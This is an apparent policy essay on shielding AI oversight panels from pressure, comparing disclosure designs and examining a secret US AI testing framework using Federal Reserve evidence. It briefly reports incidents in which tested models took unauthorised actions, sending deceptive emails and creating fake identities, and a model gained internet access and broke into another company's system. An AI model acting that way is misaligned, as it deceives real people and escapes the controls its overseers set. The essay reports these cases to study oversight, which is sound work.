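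Published reasons are a weaker safeguard, and their value depends mostly on when they appear. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, like California's SB 53, requires the company to publish its reasons for an important change within 30 days after making it. A company could therefore weaken a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change a month later. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires American agencies to publish a new rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, but exempts rules that relieve a restriction. That exemption suits a law meant to give businesses time to comply, but in AI safety the public needs notice most when a company relaxes a restriction.

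If a company published its reasons in advance, outsiders could compare them with the reasons it gave earlier. If it had said in March that its limit on deception was essential and in June that the limit was outdated, someone would ask what had changed. A company under enough pressure could still publish a poor reason and go ahead.

A supermajority rule makes it harder for outside pressure to sway enough members to decide a vote. Suppose pressure has a 30% chance of swaying each member of a five-person board, independently of the others. It would win a simple majority 16% of the time, but the four votes needed for a supermajority only 3% of the time. If the pressure is a threat to the whole company, such as the staff walkout that OpenAI's board faced in 2023, the members will probably give way together, and requiring the extra vote will add very little protection.

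Supermajority requirements also protect bad rules. Two members of that board could block a stricter limit on cyberattack skills just as easily as a looser one. This is tolerable if the original rule was reasonable, but a company could write weak rules and then make them hard to strengthen. The requirement should therefore start only after outsiders have reviewed the rules, and should lapse every two years or so unless the board renews it.

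Requiring a second body's consent may work better than requiring more votes from the first. Anthropic's executives already need approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to rely on the argument about rivals' risk. An investor's threat that frightens the directors should worry the trustees less, but the two bodies may think alike because the trustees choose most of the directors.

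## Secrecy, disclosure and public accountability

Contact bans, quiet periods and staged evidence all keep some information from overseers. The case for shielding them therefore holds only if shielding removes more distortion than information, which critics of secrecy deny.

They are partly right, but shielding differs from secrecy. Shielding limits what reaches the overseers, while secrecy limits what everyone else can learn about their work. A jury is well shielded, yet anyone can sit in on the trial and read the law it applies. The White House's 2026 framework for testing AI models is close to the opposite, because the public can't read it but three of the largest developers commented on a draft.

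### Three objections to shielding

Shielded overseers can miss facts that only outsiders have. In July 2026, while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). They created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The people who received those emails had evidence about the models that an oversight panel would have wanted.

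The best reply to this objection is that outsiders can still send evidence to a panel through its case officers, but they can do so only if they know that a review is under way and what it covers. A programmer who got a strange email, for example, could not report it to an unannounced review. The objection is therefore a good argument against keeping the review and its criteria secret, but not against banning private contact with the panel.

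A closed group may also come to think alike and have nobody to correct its mistakes. A mixed panel reduces this danger, but members who disagree about AI risk may still share a blind spot, for instance if they all learned to test models at the same two companies.

Outsiders who can see the work may notice what such a panel misses. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had gained internet access during a test and broken into another company's system. The firm that ran the test said the cause was the same type of faulty set-up that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. It is unclear whether the first disclosure helped anyone find the second fault, but a tester who reads about one such fault has a reason to check for others. This objection is a good reason to open the record after a decision, but not to let lobbyists call the panel beforehand.

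People exposed to a risk also have a right to be heard about it. Hospital patients never agreed to the risk that a model would help someone disable the hospital's computers. A hospital that wanted to use the same model to find its own security holes should be heard too. The usual reply is that the public should have its say when someone sets the limit on risk, not when a panel applies it to one model. That is a good reply when the limit is public, but when it is secret, people get no hearing at either stage.

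The premise therefore holds for a short ban on private contact, as long as evidence can still reach the decision-makers, but not for secret criteria or for results that stay secret indefinitely.

### What publication did to the Federal Reserve

Openness also has drawbacks. The best evidence of them comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, whose quiet periods limit what its members say in public. Staff used to tape its meetings to help them write the minutes, and most members thought the recordings were not kept. In autumn 1993, under pressure from the House Banking Committee, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts going back to 1976. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish each one five years after the meeting.

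Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected no outside readers with what they said once they expected some. Greenspan had told Congress that free discussion let members test new ideas and reject many of them.

At each meeting Greenspan proposed a policy and the members responded. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, coded these responses and found that after 1993 members became less willing to voice disagreement about both the interest rate and the committee's stated leaning on future changes. They attribute this to members' worries about their careers, which make open disagreement riskier when outsiders will read it. In a summary for VoxEU, they add that members had often interrupted and spoken spontaneously before 1993, and brought more prepared statements afterwards.

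Counting spoken disagreement was important because most of it does not appear in votes. In a 2005 paper, Meade estimated the rate of disagreement over interest rates in the Greenspan years at roughly 30% in discussion but only about 7.5% in formal votes.

Comparing the years before and after 1993 could mislead, because the calmer economy of the later 1990s may have given members less to argue about. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2014) addressed this by comparing newer members with veterans. Newer members are still building their reputations, so publishing transcripts should have affected them more. The final version, published in 2018, used software to sort the words spoken at 149 meetings between 1987 and 2006 into topics.

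Relative to veterans, newer members came better prepared after 1993. They covered more topics and cited more figures when the committee discussed the economy, but joined in less and asked fewer questions when it turned to the interest-rate decision. Colleagues were also more likely to take up topics that newer members raised, which Hansen and colleagues read as a sign that better preparation outweighed the conformity. Neither study shows whether the committee set better interest rates as a result.

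Formal votes changed too, but much more for one group than the other. The committee combines governors, who work in Washington with the chair, and the presidents of regional banks. The economist Calomiris (2020) gives totals from which it is possible to work out the dissents before and after the change:

| Dissenting votes | 1957–1993 | 1994–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Governors | 204 (5.5 a year) | 4 (0.2 a year) |
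| Regional bank presidents | 169 (4.6 a year) | 72 (3.6 a year) |

Publication applied to both groups, so it can't be the whole reason that governors almost stopped dissenting. Calomiris thinks members now settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting, which is easier for people who share a building. An AI panel whose members all work for the same chair could publish every vote without revealing its disagreements to outsiders.

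These changes happened even though nobody outside would read the transcripts for five years. Delaying publication may reduce its effect, but evidently doesn't remove it.

### A testing framework the public can't read

President Trump ordered the American framework on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify.

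The agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement in which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". Developers and the government together choose these organisations, which get the model early to improve their security. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was finished. Many people expected to read it, because the order had classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework itself. An official said the administration would not "broadcast" information to the whole world just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Axios' *White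 House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participants would get the details.

Some details leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Various officials conduct the review, and no single agency is in charge. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared on 10 September.

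Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which opens federal records to the public unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly all of the 132 pages in the first response were blanked out.

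The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides then reached an agreement, but the government still refused to produce the key documents. On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists them as the seven-page framework, a seven-page draft of an executive order, and 46 pages of messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access.

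The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also claimed that the framework falls under an exemption that mainly protects internal deliberation and legal advice. That exemption suits a draft order better than a finished document that officials had already reviewed with companies. The national security exemption covers properly classified information, so claiming it is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless someone classified the framework later or the official spoke imprecisely. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

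### What the secrecy protects

Some secrecy is easy to defend, because a developer that knows the exact tests can train a model to pass them. Carmakers have done something similar with crash tests. Until 2016, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American testing group, ran one of its crash tests only on the driver's side, and manufacturers knew this. That year it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one did well enough for a good rating.

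The names of trusted partners are also sensitive. A hacker who wanted an unreleased model could use the list to find the partner with the worst security. The government adds that it derived the list from confidential customer lists that companies submitted.

Parts of the framework can still be public even if others must stay secret. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that evaluators should not publish anything that would help an attacker, but sees no reason to conceal which models are covered or the criteria for judging them. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) cites export controls as a precedent. For decades the US published the encryption key lengths that brought a product under those controls, but kept its assessment methods classified.

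Semafor argues instead that the government has little to hide yet because the science of testing models is so young. The undefined terms in the leaked account support this. If Semafor is right, publication would reveal few secrets, but it would show how much the reviewers are improvising. That may be embarrassing, but outsiders need to know it in order to help.

### How secrecy can hide pressure

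Secrecy protects reviewers from campaigners, who can't target them without knowing that a model is under review. The framework does not protect reviewers from the companies under review, which have the most to gain from influencing them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the draft, and companies under review, unlike smaller developers, know when the review starts and whom to call. Nolan reports that smaller developers fear customers will prefer closed models labeled "government-approved", a label they had no part in defining.

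Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell a favour from an honest decision. Cato points out that an approval could result from political connections, and that people can suspect the same of a refusal. De Mooy writes that in summer 2026 an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, with no published criteria or defined way to get them reinstated. The shutdown may have been a sound response to a dangerous model, but outsiders had some reason to wonder whether it was retaliation because, as Allen notes, the administration had already retaliated against an AI company for limiting the use of its technology.

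A faster or slower review is probably the easiest favour or punishment to conceal. If one developer's model gets through review in two days and its competitor's takes 28, the average is 15 days, which looks normal. De Mooy's proposed annual statistics would reveal the difference only if they listed each model separately.

De Mooy also wants a model to go ahead when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific law and states its basis. This would stop officials from punishing a developer by doing nothing, but a developer could benefit from being slow to hand over what the testers need. It would be better to require the government to answer by day 30 and publish its reason, even if the answer is "not yet" because a test is missing.

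Withholding test results also hides pressure on the testers. CAISI used to publish its evaluations, including research on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In a letter released in June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let publication resume, arguing that open findings help other researchers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department to justify the block on publication.

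Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who told the centre to stop publishing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Cairncross's office also withheld the framework and asked developers to keep new models from British testers until Americans had tested them. Each step has a plausible security reason, but together they leave few people able to check the government's work.

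Britain's institute has shown that a public tester can disclose an awkward result. When it reported the 19 unauthorised actions, it said that it had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safety filters. It also reported that the models had deceived real people and that its own controls had been too weak. CAISSI could not easily have made the same kind of disclosure to the American public.

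### Four kinds of disclosure

| Design | What outsiders learn | Pressure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Live public meetings | The arguments as members make them | Playing to the audience; lobbying of members who seem undecided |
| Prompt written reasons with dissents | The finding, its grounds and any disagreement | Campaigns against named dissenters; a push for unanimity |
| Full records after a delay | How the panel reached its finding | Speaking for the record; private deals beforehand |
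| Review by a cleared outside body | Whether someone who saw the secret evidence agrees | Pressure on the reviewers through contracts and clearances |

Live public meetings make it hard to misrepresent what an overseer heard. The FDA's outside advisers voted in public on the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, so everyone could see that they found the main evidence unconvincing before the agency approved the drug. A 1976 law requires federal agencies run by several members to hold most of their meetings in public, but members have often responded by working through staff or voting in writing instead. A live meeting about a model's cyberattack skills would also reveal the details to attackers, and investors would trade on the overseers' reactions.

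Decision-makers can publish their reasons without the dangerous details. Those reasons are most useful if they appear with the decision, while others can still act on them. If a dissenter writes that nobody tested the model with its filters off, a journalist can ask the developer about it the same day. De Mooy would limit the government to a fixed list of outcomes, such as release with conditions or delay for more evidence, each with a written rationale. This would make it harder to hide a refusal behind vague language.

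Naming panel members who dissent makes them easy to punish. The European Central Bank does not publish how individual members of its Governing Council vote, partly to protect them from their own governments. An AI panel could publish dissents unsigned, although on a panel of five the developer could probably guess who wrote them. Members with secure posts should sign their dissents so that readers can check whether someone always votes the same way. Anonymity matters more for members who depend on a developer or a minister for their next job.

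Company committees could give written reasons too. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee twice requested a delay, and the public learned of this because the committee's chair testified in a lawsuit. A short notice at the time would have shown outsiders that the committee was using its powers and made it more awkward for anyone to overrule it quietly.

Full records of a panel's discussions include details that its polished reasons omit, such as a member changing sides after the chair mentioned the launch date. The delay before publication is hard to choose. If the panel waited five years, as the Federal Reserve does, the model would be long out of use and the people who could learn from the mistake might have left. If it waited only six months, junior members would still need the chair's goodwill. The panel could publish the records without names after two years and add the names once the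 members had left. This would not stop private deals, so the panel would still need its log of contacts.

An outside body whose members are cleared to see classified material can check a decision within weeks. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) describes a proposal for this kind of check. According to the proposal, the American framework lets the same people set the standards and decide whether a model meets them, with no outside expert to catch errors. Federally funded research centres, which do technical work for the government under long contracts, would assess the standards instead.

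A weakness of the proposal is that the Defense Department would choose the centres. That department includes the NSA, whose director decides which models the framework covers, so a centre that criticised the director's threshold would be criticising part of the department that had selected it. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the reviewer itself and paying for several years of its work in advance.

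The reviewer also needs somewhere to report officials who ignore it. De Mooy suggests Congress or an inspector general, who acts as an agency's internal watchdog. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, so Congress is the safer choice. The reviewer could send its classified findings to committees of both chambers. It could also publish a single page, identifying the decision and stating whether it agreed and how much of the evidence it saw.
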